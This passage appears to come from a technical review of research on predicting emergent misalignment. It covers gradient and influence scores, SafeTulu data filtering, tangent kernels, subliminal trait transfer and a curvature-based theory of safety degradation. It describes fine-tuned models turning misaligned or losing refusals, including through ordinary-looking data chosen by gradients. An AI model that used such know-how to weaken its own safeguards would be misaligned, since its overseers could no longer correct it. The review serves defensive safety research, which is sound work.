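Scoring 1,000 examples with the better target took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues also show that dropping the Hessian and the links between different inputs leaves a much simpler quantity, the inner product of v with the loss gradient at the activations. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine version of this quantity in their inoculation experiments. A further simplification, projecting an example's activations directly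 onto v, takes only 57 seconds, but on the math dataset it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

Concept Influence still uses the fine-tuned model's weights and answers, and someone has to choose "evil" as the concept. Kowal and colleagues avoided choosing a concept by hand in a toy test. They trained a tiny 33-million-parameter model to show a hidden behavior, then searched automatically for internal features that had appeared during that training. Using these features as targets, they could find the responsible examples with an average precision of 0.946 (0.5 would be chance) without needing to know what the behavior was. A similar search might help explain an unexpected shift, but only after it has occurred.

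### Filtering a large dataset before training

Reddy and colleagues used gradients to filter Tulu 3, a real post-training dataset of 939,343 examples of chat, code, math and other tasks. They computed compressed gradients for all the examples with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model that they had not fine-tuned on harmful data. This took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. As targets, they used the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, grouped into clusters. They removed the 20% of Tulu examples whose gradients were most similar to these targets and called the remainder SafeTulu.

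Reddy and colleagues then trained larger models from three families on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data. For one version, a language model removed the 20% of examples it rated least safe. For another, they applied He and colleagues' method. The table shows the unsafe-response rate on an adversarial safety test, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
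|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates on a second test, with improvements of 3 to 7 percentage points. Scores for general knowledge, coding, math and medicine mostly stayed close to those from the full dataset.

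The method from He et al. did worse here even though its target includes refusals. This doesn't show that refusals are unhelpful, because the method also compares each example with a single average of the harmful answers, while Reddy et al. use many clusters.

SafeTulu's ranking has clear flaws. The filter removed about 40% of two subsets meant to teach safety, including some short refusals of harmful requests. The scores probably reflect an example's subject in part, since a refusal and a harmful answer can concern the same request. The filter's effect also depended on how much data it removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the unsafe-response rate fell steadily as the filter removed up to 20% of the data, but when it removed 40%, the rate rose back to 39.0%, slightly above the rate for the full dataset.

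### Why SafeTulu works when the insecure-code scores don't

The insecure-code scores used the same kind of gradients, also from models without harmful fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues think the link between insecure code and hostile answers is less direct and so depends more on the model and its stage of training. SafeTulu's target, by contrast, is a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. Chat examples, lists and refusals can all change how a model begins its reply, so their gradients may overlap with that target from the start.

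Tulu's data also makes the task easier, because its examples differ in subject, format and directness, and any of these differences might affect safety. The insecure and secure replies are closely matched, so a score must detect the effect of a security flaw among many shared features.

The filter's tolerance for mistakes probably doesn't fully explain its success. Suppose a small number of examples did all the damage, and the scores picked them out only as well as Qwen's starting gradients picked out insecure code (an AUROC of 0.552). If the scores followed bell curves, removing the top 20% would remove only about a quarter of the damaging examples. That seems too few to cut Qwen's unsafe-response rate from 47.7% to 37.0%. Either the signal in Tulu is stronger, or the damage is concentrated in examples with extreme scores. We can't tell which, because Tulu has no labels for damaging examples.

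SafeTulu is better evidence for forecasting than the studies of fine-tuned models, because its scores were computed before training began. It shows that gradients from one model can identify data whose removal makes other models safer. But the scores don't predict how much safer those models become, and the target was a known kind of failure. The bad-advice data would allow a more direct test of emergent misalignment. Researchers could score it at OLMo's starting weights, retrain on each tenth of the ranking, and check whether misalignment rates differ as much between tenths as they did with scores from the final checkpoint.

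## How long does a forecast from the starting weights stay valid?

Scores like those behind SafeTulu use gradients from before training, so they go out of date if training changes those gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) measured this change in RoBERTa-base, the small model that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues later linearized.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* defines "kernel behavior", its term for the lazy regime, by two properties. Linearization means the current gradients, multiplied by the change in the weights, predict how each training step changes the output. Fixed features means the gradients stay close to their starting values. A model whose gradients drift slowly can have linearization without fixed features. Its current gradients then predict how the next step will change the output, but its starting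 gradients don't predict the effect of the hundredth step.

Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with kernel regression that used gradients at the starting weights. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence implies another, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 tasks, and eight of those consistently showed kernel behavior. With 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 88.3% on a sentiment task where fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, it scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

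The criteria were loose. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and it used the final weight changes, so this was a test of linearity, not a forecast. The kernel counted as fixed if the average relative change in its entries was less than 2, so a typical entry could double.

Malladi and colleagues also proved that very wide models show kernel behavior when the pretrained model can already nearly do the task, because the initial error is small and the weights barely have to move. Consistent with this, kernel behavior depended on phrasing the task as a natural fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "It was great" or "It was terrible" after a review. The prompt for sorting questions, by contrast, was just a colon. Fine-tuning on bad advice probably fits the theorem's condition poorly, because it trains an instruction-tuned model to give answers it would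 normally avoid.

A model can also leave the lazy regime on a task it could learn without leaving. The kernel solved a news-topic task, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behavior on that task. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough to learn the task, while the best-performing runs used a larger one.

### Nearly constant kernels in larger models

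*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* covers more recent models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers computed the tangent kernel on a fixed set of inputs before training and after each epoch (one pass through the data). They then compared these kernels by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other.

For two 8-billion-parameter models trained on financial, medical, legal and depression-diagnosis tasks, the similarity stayed above 0.99 in almost every measurement over 10 epochs. The lowest average was 0.979. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered the similarity only slightly, to 0.985 in the worst case. On the financial task, one model still had a similarity of about 0.999 after 50 epochs. Raising the learning rate to 100 times its normal value in that experiment made training diverge.

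These numbers seem to favor first-order forecasts, but a similarity of 0.99 allows more change than it suggests. The paper proves that if the similarity stays at or above 1 − ε, training follows the starting kernel, at a changing speed, plus an error of at most

√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

times the size of the starting kernel, for a given error on the training data. At a similarity of 0.99, the bound is 14%, and at 0.999 it is 4.5%. A weak link between training examples and unrelated questions could be smaller than either.

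For example, a kernel for 50 coding requests and 50 unrelated questions might have entries of 1 for two texts from the same group and 0.02 for texts from different groups. If training turns every 0.02 into −0.02, the effect of the coding data on the questions reverses, yet the kernels before and after training have a similarity of 0.9992. If training instead raises every 0.02 to 0.1, the effect becomes five times as strong, and the similarity is still 0.997.

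The published measurements also leave out the kernel entries that matter most for a persona shift, which are the ones linking the training task to unrelated questions. Each kernel covered inputs from a single domain, such as 100 financial examples. The missing entries can change while the kernel stays stable within a classification task.

The researchers also approximated the kernel, using the gradient of the sum of all the logits, a sum that can change without affecting any probability. The approximate kernel still ranked pairs of inputs much as the standard one did, with rank correlations of 0.957 to 0.999, but this result was again within a domain.

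A model's internal representations can change even if its kernel stays constant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that in very wide networks in the lazy regime, hidden layers change as a whole, although single neurons hardly do. A stable kernel is enough for first-order forecasting, so a change in hidden activations after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that a forecast would fail.

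### Keeping the model close to its start

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues took a different approach and forced the model to stay near its starting weights. Their penalty adds λ/2 times the squared distance from those weights to the loss. For squared error, they calculate how long a guarantee on the gap between the real and linearized models lasts. Let ρ be the radius of a region around the starting weights in which the outputs and their gradients change at a limited rate. Let s be the maximum rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and ‖r‖ the size of the initial error. The critical penalty is

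λ₀ = 2s‖r‖ / ρ

Without a penalty, the guarantee lasts for a training time of 1/λ₀, where training time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a penalty of half λ₀, it lasts 1.39 times as long. With a penalty of λ₀ or more, it holds indefinitely, though the gap it permits keeps growing with time. A larger initial error shortens the guaranteed time, so a forecast should stay valid for less time when the training data contradicts how the model already tends to respond.

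In their sentiment experiment, the strongest penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.29. As the earlier comparison showed, this narrowed the gap to the linearized model but didn't close it. A developer could use such a penalty to keep the weights closer to their starting values, with some loss of accuracy, but these results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning stays lazy without one. The tasks were again classification, and neither this work nor the kernel measurements tested a persona.

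### A gradient alignment that reverses

For preferences and personality traits, the best evidence comes from a subliminal learning experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Kim and Choi trained two small student models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or numbers. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists, a judge model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, either given a prompt about loving an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The student never saw the judge's words, and the rules for the lists excluded the animal's name.

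Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. They measured the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, and defined transfer as half the difference between the two runs' changes in this margin. They combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two types of list and six animal pairs into 48 conditions. Two conditions failed a validity check before training. The preference transferred in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate.

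The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired runs, and the students' sampled choice of animal changed in only two cells.

Before training, Kim and Choi calculated how well each judge's preferences matched the student's gradients. For a list c, let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores, and let k(c) be the inner product of the gradient of the animal margin and the gradient of the list's log-probability. With plain gradient descent, the first step's contribution to transfer is

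transfer after one step ≈ η Σ d(c) k(c)

Gradient alignment here means the correlation between d and k. It is positive when the first step should move the student toward its judge's animal.

This number had some success in predicting transfer 80 steps later. Averaged over eight versions of each judge, it had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer across 35 cells. Two other comparisons, one across 40 animal pairs and one across 48 combinations of fine-tuned judge and animal pair, gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.65. The starting measurement therefore accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of the variation. Individual cells could differ greatly from the forecast:

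| Student | Source of judge's preference | Lists | Animal pair | Gradient alignment at start | Transfer at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fine-tuning | Invented words | Sloth and lemur | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Qwen | Prompt | Invented words | Warbler and slug | 0.333 | 0.074 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning | Numbers | Sloth and lemur | −0.109 | 0.011 |
| Llama | Prompt | Numbers | Shrew and cuttlefish | 0.421 | 0.007 (not significant) |

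In the last column, the signs can be compared across models, but the sizes only roughly, because the same update moves Llama's margin about 2.5 times as much as Qwen's. The forecast had the wrong sign in the third row. The fourth row had the highest starting alignment of all the cells, yet Kim and Choi detected no transfer there.

Recordings made during training show why this can happen. In a Qwen cell with elephants and tigers, the alignment reversed in all four recorded pairs of runs, although the student still moved toward its judge's animal. In a Llama cell with warblers and slugs, the alignment was indistinguishable from zero at the start and developed during training.

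Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, traits that are closer to a persona. Of the 12 new cells, three with weak starting alignment showed no transfer. The other nine all started in the predicted direction and were still moving that way at step 8. By step 80, two Qwen cells had moved significantly in the opposite direction, even though their starting alignments were clearly positive (0.23 for rudeness and 0.32 for persuasiveness).

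The linear approximation was more reliable than the starting gradient. Kim and Choi recomputed the gradient at saved checkpoints and multiplied it by the actual weight changes. The calculated changes in transfer had the correct sign in 59 of 60 intervals and a correlation of 0.93 with the actual changes. The starting gradient couldn't rank the outcomes of individual pairs of runs, which emerged between steps 24 and 48. In Malladi and colleagues' terms, the students showed linearization over short intervals but not fixed features.

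Drifting gradients may not explain every error. Kim and Choi calculated the starting alignment for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW. One early pathway in the network accounted for 76 to 85% of the plain gradient they measured but at most 13% of AdamW's update. Some forecasts may therefore have been wrong from the start because they assumed the wrong optimizer. Reinforcement learning is also hard to forecast because the student generates its own training data, which changes as the student does. The gradients might stay useful for longer with a fixed dataset of insecure code.

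Liu and colleagues used fixed datasets in their supervised experiments on subliminal learning. The predicted and measured effects of single updates nearly matched at the start, and the two stayed close when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison every five steps. These effects correlated only weakly with an example's trait score at the start (0.05 to 0.27 across settings), and the correlation rose and fell during training. But the scores ranked whole datasets well. Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group. A group's average score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's drift toward the trait after 200 steps.

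Averaging explains part of this improvement, since each point in the second comparison is a whole training run instead of one example. The scores also come from log-probabilities under different prompts rather than gradients. Still, the result shows that a measurement at the starting weights can rank datasets correctly over 200 steps even when the effect of each example varies.

### What the optimizer carries forward

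Adam also complicates long forecasts because each update uses a stored average of past gradients, called the first moment. An example can therefore keep changing the weights after it is no longer in the training data.

*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) isolated this effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Xu trained one copy on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls and another on numbers from a neutral teacher, then continued training both without any owl data. At the start of this second stage, Xu copied only the optimizer's first moment from the owl run into the neutral run. This left the neutral model's weights and outputs unchanged at first, but they began to change as training continued. Copying both the weights and the first moment reproduced nearly all of the owl data's effect on behavior.

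Later training also determined whether that effect was positive or negative. Xu continued training from the same saved states in three specially constructed ways. Relative to matched neutral runs, the difference in log-probability between the trait answer and a reference answer changed by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. In another test, with 42 ordinary continuations that differed only in their random data schedules, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13.

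Xu's first-order calculation predicted the sign correctly in all 42 cases, but it needed all eight of the remaining training updates. When Xu included only the first one, two or four, the calculation did worse than simple baselines. A forecast from the starting weights can't use these later updates unless someone simulates the training run. Even then, the order of the batches may matter as well as their content.

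These continuations lasted only eight updates in the main tests and 16 in an extension, and the source signal was weak. In a long run on thousands of insecure-code examples, almost every batch pushes the model toward the same task, so their order probably matters less. The result is most relevant to mixed datasets, or to consecutive fine-tuning stages if developers keep the optimizer's state between them.

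### When a smooth change looks sudden

Some researchers describe emergent misalignment as a phase transition, a sudden switch between types of behavior. A real switch would make first-order forecasts less reliable, since it would suggest that the gradients had also changed quickly. But a sudden rise in misaligned answers isn't enough to show a real switch, because, as *An Emergent Mirage* points out, coarse measurements can make a continuous change look abrupt.

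Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and rise by 0.1 at every step. The misalignment rate is 0.03% at the start and 1.8% at step 40, when a sample of 400 answers would contain about seven misaligned ones. The rate reaches 12% at step 60, 50% at step 80 and 88% at step 100. A graph of the rate would look flat for 40 steps before rising sharply, even though the log-odds rise linearly and a first-order forecast of them would be exact.

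The same reasoning applies to the late onset of misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved eight checkpoints during runs of about 40 steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint where they were not significantly less aligned than models trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, showed almost no difference until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply.

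Schreiber and Goldstein scored answers from 0 to 10 instead of counting bad ones, but this doesn't remove the problem. If most answers are either fine or terrible, the average score falls in proportion to the share of terrible answers. Their significance test also delays the apparent onset because it can't detect a small early rise in bad answers.

A model with fixed features could even reproduce the late onset. In the two-prompt example, the unrelated prompt's log-odds rise half as much as the training prompt's. Suppose the bad answer starts at 10% on the training prompt, as before, but at 0.25% on the unrelated one. When it reaches 93% on the training prompt, it is at only 2.7% on the unrelated prompt. Further training to 99.9% adds less than seven percentage points on the training prompt but takes the unrelated prompt to 19%, because the log-odds keep rising substantially even when the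 training prompt's probability is close to 100%.

This example also implies a relationship between misalignment and training loss. Once the model gives the trained answer with high probability, the log-odds of that answer are roughly the negative logarithm of the loss. Each halving of the loss then adds 0.69 to the log-odds on the training prompt and 0.35 on the unrelated prompt. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment similarly rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. The match is only suggestive, because they measured alignment scores instead of log-odds, and the loss on real text doesn't approach zero.

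A similar explanation may account for delays between different bad behaviors. The 2026 study *Emergent Misalignment* evaluated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint while training it on flawed medical data. Hallucinations increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did, and the researchers describe the overall change as gradual. If malicious answers started with much lower log-odds, they would appear later even if both behaviors rose at the same speed. The two don't always rise together, since training on flawed math data increased hallucinations without producing malicious answers.

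Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the transition into parts using order parameters, which in physics are quantities that show which phase a system is in. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Different starting probabilities might also explain this order. Because alignment's share is so small, a method that predicts most of the change in a model's answers could still miss the part that matters for safety.

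### Evidence that doesn't depend on sampled answers

Measurements of weights and log-probabilities avoid this problem. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter to make models misaligned. This is the smallest possible form of LoRA, in which A and B are single vectors, so the adapter's direction is easy to follow during training. According to *An Emergent Mirage*, they found a sharp transition in which these vectors suddenly rotated as misalignment began.

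*An Emergent Mirage* repeated this analysis while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. For each step, the researchers compared the direction to the adapter's position five steps earlier with the direction to its position five steps later. The cosine between these directions is −1 if the adapter moved in a straight line and +1 if it reversed direction. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. The later phases had many peaks and troughs but no similar spike.

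This weakens the case for a phase transition but doesn't settle it. The researchers appear to have compared the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a larger, rank-32 adapter, which may have changed at a different time. They also used only one model.

Even a reliable rotation would not prove that the gradients had changed, because a linearized model can also change direction during training. It learns some patterns quickly, and once their errors have shrunk, slower patterns determine the direction of later updates. A rank-1 adapter can also turn because the model uses the product of A and B, so the gradient for each vector depends on the current value of the other.

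Kim and Choi provide the strongest evidence against forecasting from a fixed starting gradient, because they measured log-probabilities and found that some traits moved in the predicted direction at first and in the opposite direction later. Nadaf's margin is also a log-probability measure, but its relationship to the first-step reading hardly changed between steps 20 and 375. Nadaf trained on a fixed dataset and Kim and Choi did not, which may explain much of the difference.

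No published experiment seems to have trained a linearized language model on insecure code, bad medical advice or any other misalignment dataset. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained linearized models only for classification, and the misalignment studies examined only ordinary models. Without comparing the two kinds of model on the same misalignment data, nobody can say how much of the broad shift would remain if the gradients stayed at their starting values.

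## Can training bend toward misalignment when the first step does not?

In one of Kim and Choi's runs, the gradient alignment was indistinguishable from zero at the start and developed during training. In February 2026, researchers at Princeton proposed that the curvature of the training loss can turn later updates toward directions that the first update avoided, which could produce this pattern. A one-step forecast that is accurate for the first step could therefore be wrong about the full run. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the Princeton group, restated the theory in June.

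The theory is meant to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, even though only a few directions in the space of a model's billions of weights seem to matter for safety. If d of n directions matter, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in them, which is about 1.4 parts per billion for 10 directions out of 7 billion. But training updates aren't random, and even an update that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions may not stay that way.

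### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory measures how much a weight change alters a model's answers to alignment-related prompts, such as harmful requests, with the Fisher information matrix F. If s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, F is the average of ssᵀ over these prompts and the model's own answers to them. For a small weight change v,

v · Fv = average of (v · s)²

To first order, this is the average squared change in the log-probabilities. Half of it approximates the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after the change. The population tangent kernel played a similar role in the spillover theorem, which derived broad change without any curvature.

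The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the model's sensitivity along one of them. The d directions with the largest eigenvalues span the alignment-sensitive subspace. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, g₀ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H the Hessian of that loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

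- **Concentrated sensitivity:** each of the d largest eigenvalues is at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first gradient almost misses the subspace, so ‖Pg₀‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** moving along the first gradient turns later gradients toward the subspace, so ‖F^½PHg₀‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

F^½ weights each eigenvector of F by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the alignment loss from a movement is half the squared length of the weighted movement.

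The drift follows from a short calculation. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g, where g is the current gradient. After a training time t they have moved by about −tg₀, which changes the gradient to about g₀ − tHg₀. Adding up the velocity over time gives

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g₀ + ½t² Hg₀ + terms in t³ and higher

The first term hardly enters the sensitive subspace, but the second does. The weighted drift into the subspace is therefore at least about ½γt², minus a term proportional to εt. If ε is negligible, the drift grows with the square of training time, and the alignment loss with the fourth power:

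alignment loss ≈ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the first gradient does overlap with the subspace, the drift is proportional to t from the start and the loss grows with t².

The Princeton proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It allows an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance is proportional to t. For small t, an error of order t³ can be larger than t⁴, so the lower bound is vacuous. The law is still plausible when the first gradient has exactly no effect on the answers to alignment prompts. The log-probabilities of those answers then change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence in proportion to t⁴, unless the leading terms cancel.

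### A path that bends

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. The training loss is −x − 0.5xy and the alignment loss is 2y². At the start, the gradient of the training loss is (−1, 0), so the first step raises x and leaves y unchanged. A first-order forecast extends this step and predicts that y, and so the alignment loss, will stay at zero.

As x grows, however, increasing y begins to reduce the training loss. Under gradient flow, x rises at a rate of 1 + 0.5y and y at a rate of 0.5x, which gives y = 2cosh(t/2) − 2. At t = 0.5, y is about 0.063 and the alignment loss is about 0.008. At t = 1, they are 0.255 and 0.130. Doubling t therefore multiplies the alignment loss by about 16, as the theory predicts.

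The formula's predicted sizes are also nearly right. Hg₀ is (0, 0.5), so the predicted drift in y is t²/4, which is 0.0625 at t = 0.5 and 0.25 at t = 1. The alignment loss has curvature 4 along y, so γ is √4 × 0.5 = 1, and the predicted losses at those times are 0.0078 and 0.125.

Curvature can also cause a forecast to have the wrong sign. If we add 0.02y to the training loss, the first step lowers y slightly. The one-step forecast for t = 1 is −0.02, but the true value is +0.234. Curvature could also explain runs like Kim and Choi's, in which a trait first moved as predicted and later moved in the opposite direction, but they didn't measure curvature.

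### Bending without feature change

A training path can bend even if the model's features never change. Suppose a linear model starts with x and y at zero and trains on squared error to make both 2x + y and x − y equal to 1. At first, the two examples pull y equally in opposite directions, so the first step changes only x. But the model fits the examples at different speeds, so the pulls on y stop canceling, and training moves toward the only solution, x = 2/3 and y = −1/3.

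The Hessian combines this effect with feature change. For a model with outputs f, it is

H = Jᵀ(curvature of the loss in f)J + Σ (slope of the loss in f) × (second derivatives of f)

where J is the table of the outputs' gradients and the sum runs over the outputs. The linearized model keeps the first part and drops the second. In the linear example, only the first part exists, and training the linearized model to the end gives the right answer. In the earlier example, we can treat x + 0.5xy as the model's output and its negative as the loss. The linearized output is then just x, so y never moves, however long training lasts.

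The Alignment Instability Condition uses the whole Hessian without separating its two parts. If the condition holds, a one-step forecast can miss the drift, but a linearized model might still capture it, so the condition can't show that broad misalignment requires feature change. Testing that would require calculating the two parts of Hg₀ separately for a dataset such as insecure code.

### A loss that starts with no slope

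The theory assumes that the starting model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers on alignment prompts. The alignment loss is then at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the first-order forecast of its change is zero for every dataset, including one full of openly harmful answers. First-order forecasts therefore fail partly because of this choice of loss.

An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one, a lower bound on how the loss grows near the starting weights. This still requires the gradient to be zero, because with a nonzero gradient some tiny weight change would improve the model's alignment, which the bound rules out. Real models aren't at such an optimum. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave some unsafe responses even before further training.

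A misalignment margin, by contrast, can rise or fall from its starting value, and its gradient is generally not zero. In the two-weight example, it corresponds to y rather than 2y². The forecast for y fails only because the first step happens to leave y unchanged, whereas Nadaf's first step on insecure code moves the margin.

That first step had a large predicted effect, even though its cosine with the margin's gradient was only about 0.02, because it changed billions of weights at once. When the initial overlap is small, the linear part of the drift dominates until roughly t = 2ε/γ, with ε and γ both measured in the sensitivity-weighted units. Nobody has measured γ for a misalignment dataset, so we can't tell whether this point comes after one step or after the end of training.

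The February paper concludes that first-order methods cannot detect or defend against the problem and calls the fragility intrinsic to gradient descent. Turbal and colleagues conclude only that the conditions are sufficient for first-order protection to fail under gradient descent. This narrower claim is closer to what the mathematics supports, though their abstract still says the conditions guarantee degradation.

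### Are the sensitive directions few?

The Princeton researchers tested the concentration requirement on gradients from 100 safe answers. They compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

Guo and colleagues compared refusals with answers to science questions. In a baseline version of the model, the 64 largest eigenvalues of each weight matrix held 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. By another measure, refusals depended on about 8 directions and science answers on about 11. Sensitivity seems more concentrated for safety, but it is also fairly concentrated for other abilities.

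Their other measurements fit the theory less well. Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so the aligned model was flatter, not sharper. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then multiplied the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices by 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. The main proof treats F as fixed. An extension lets the sensitive directions rotate, but it works only if the curvature coupling is stronger than the rotation.

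These changes in sharpness may partly result from the weakened refusals they are supposed to explain. Guo and colleagues built F from the gradients of fixed refusals. Once a model gives a refusal with near certainty, the refusal's gradient is small. If fine-tuning then makes the refusal less likely, the gradient grows again, which could increase the measured sharpness.

Nadaf measured curvature along eight weight directions taken from the finished updates of broadly misaligned models. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of random directions, and fewer directions accounted for most of it. The behavioral loss also rose with the square of the distance moved along them (the fitted exponent was 2.00), so these directions weren't unusually flat. These results are consistent with behavior being sensitive to a few directions, but Nadaf didn't run the same test on directions from harmless fine-tuning,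 which might be just as sensitive.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* tests whether safety-relevant behavior is concentrated in particular subspaces and argues that no distinct safety subspace exists. The theory could still hold, because its proof doesn't require the sensitive directions to serve only safety. But if they overlap with directions that ordinary tasks use, the first gradient is less likely to meet the theory's requirement that it be orthogonal to them.

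### The overlap score

To test whether movement in sensitive directions accompanies harm, the Princeton researchers calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. If Δ is the compressed weight change and F the compressed Fisher matrix, then

overlap score = Δ · FΔ

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. "Selected Alpaca" is a set of 100 ordinary-looking examples chosen with He and colleagues' gradient method.

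| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
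| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful data, while the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. Selected Alpaca did a lot of damage, but its overlap score didn't clearly stand out from those of the ordinary datasets. Overlap also failed to predict the effect of the math data, which scored low but raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

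Under LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix from the starting model less relevant. They also suspect that LoRA strengthens the effect of curvature. No one has tested either explanation. Most misalignment experiments in this field use LoRA.

The score is meant to assess risk in advance, but it requires the finished weight change, so a developer could calculate it before evaluating the model but not before training it. The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a dataset could score high just by causing larger updates. Answering harmful requests is also different from emergent misalignment, since the original insecure-code model showed emergent misalignment but refused to give a napalm recipe.

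### Has anyone measured the fourth power?

The Princeton experiments compared finished models. They did not estimate the curvature coupling or track how alignment loss grew during training, so they did not measure the fourth-power law. A direct test would measure alignment loss at many early checkpoints and plot it against training time on logarithmic axes, where a fourth-power law gives a line with a slope of 4.

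The measured exponent would depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training time or step count. If the learning rate rises linearly during warm-up, training time grows with the square of the number of steps, so a fourth-power law in training time would appear as an eighth-power law in step count. Adam's steps don't follow the gradient, so the law may not apply to it at all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a time course in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They defined "danger directions" as the weight changes from fine-tuning on unsafe examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved along these directions. The drift was fast at first, rising from 0 to 6.0 while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.0.

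The late collapse resembles the fourth-power law, but the drift does not. According to the theory, drift into the sensitive subspace should start slowly and speed up. Here it started quickly, which suggests that the early gradients already pointed partly in a dangerous direction. The comparison is imperfect because a danger direction isn't the same as a Fisher direction. A straight path would also produce a slow start in the loss, since the loss near a minimum grows with the square of the distance. The pattern also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more steadily when trained on Alpaca.

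Wang, Zhang and colleagues also scored training examples by whether a single gradient step would move the weights toward danger or safety. The scores separated risky examples from safe ones better when the gradients came from weights at which safety was especially sensitive to changes. With those scores, Qwen answered 71% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group of 1,000 examples and 3% after training on the safest group. With gradients from less sensitive weights, the figures were 38% and 1%. Some of the sensitive weights came from checkpoints partway through fine-tuning, so the better scores weren't true forecasts from the starting weights. Scores from the less sensitive weights still put the groups in nearly the correct order.

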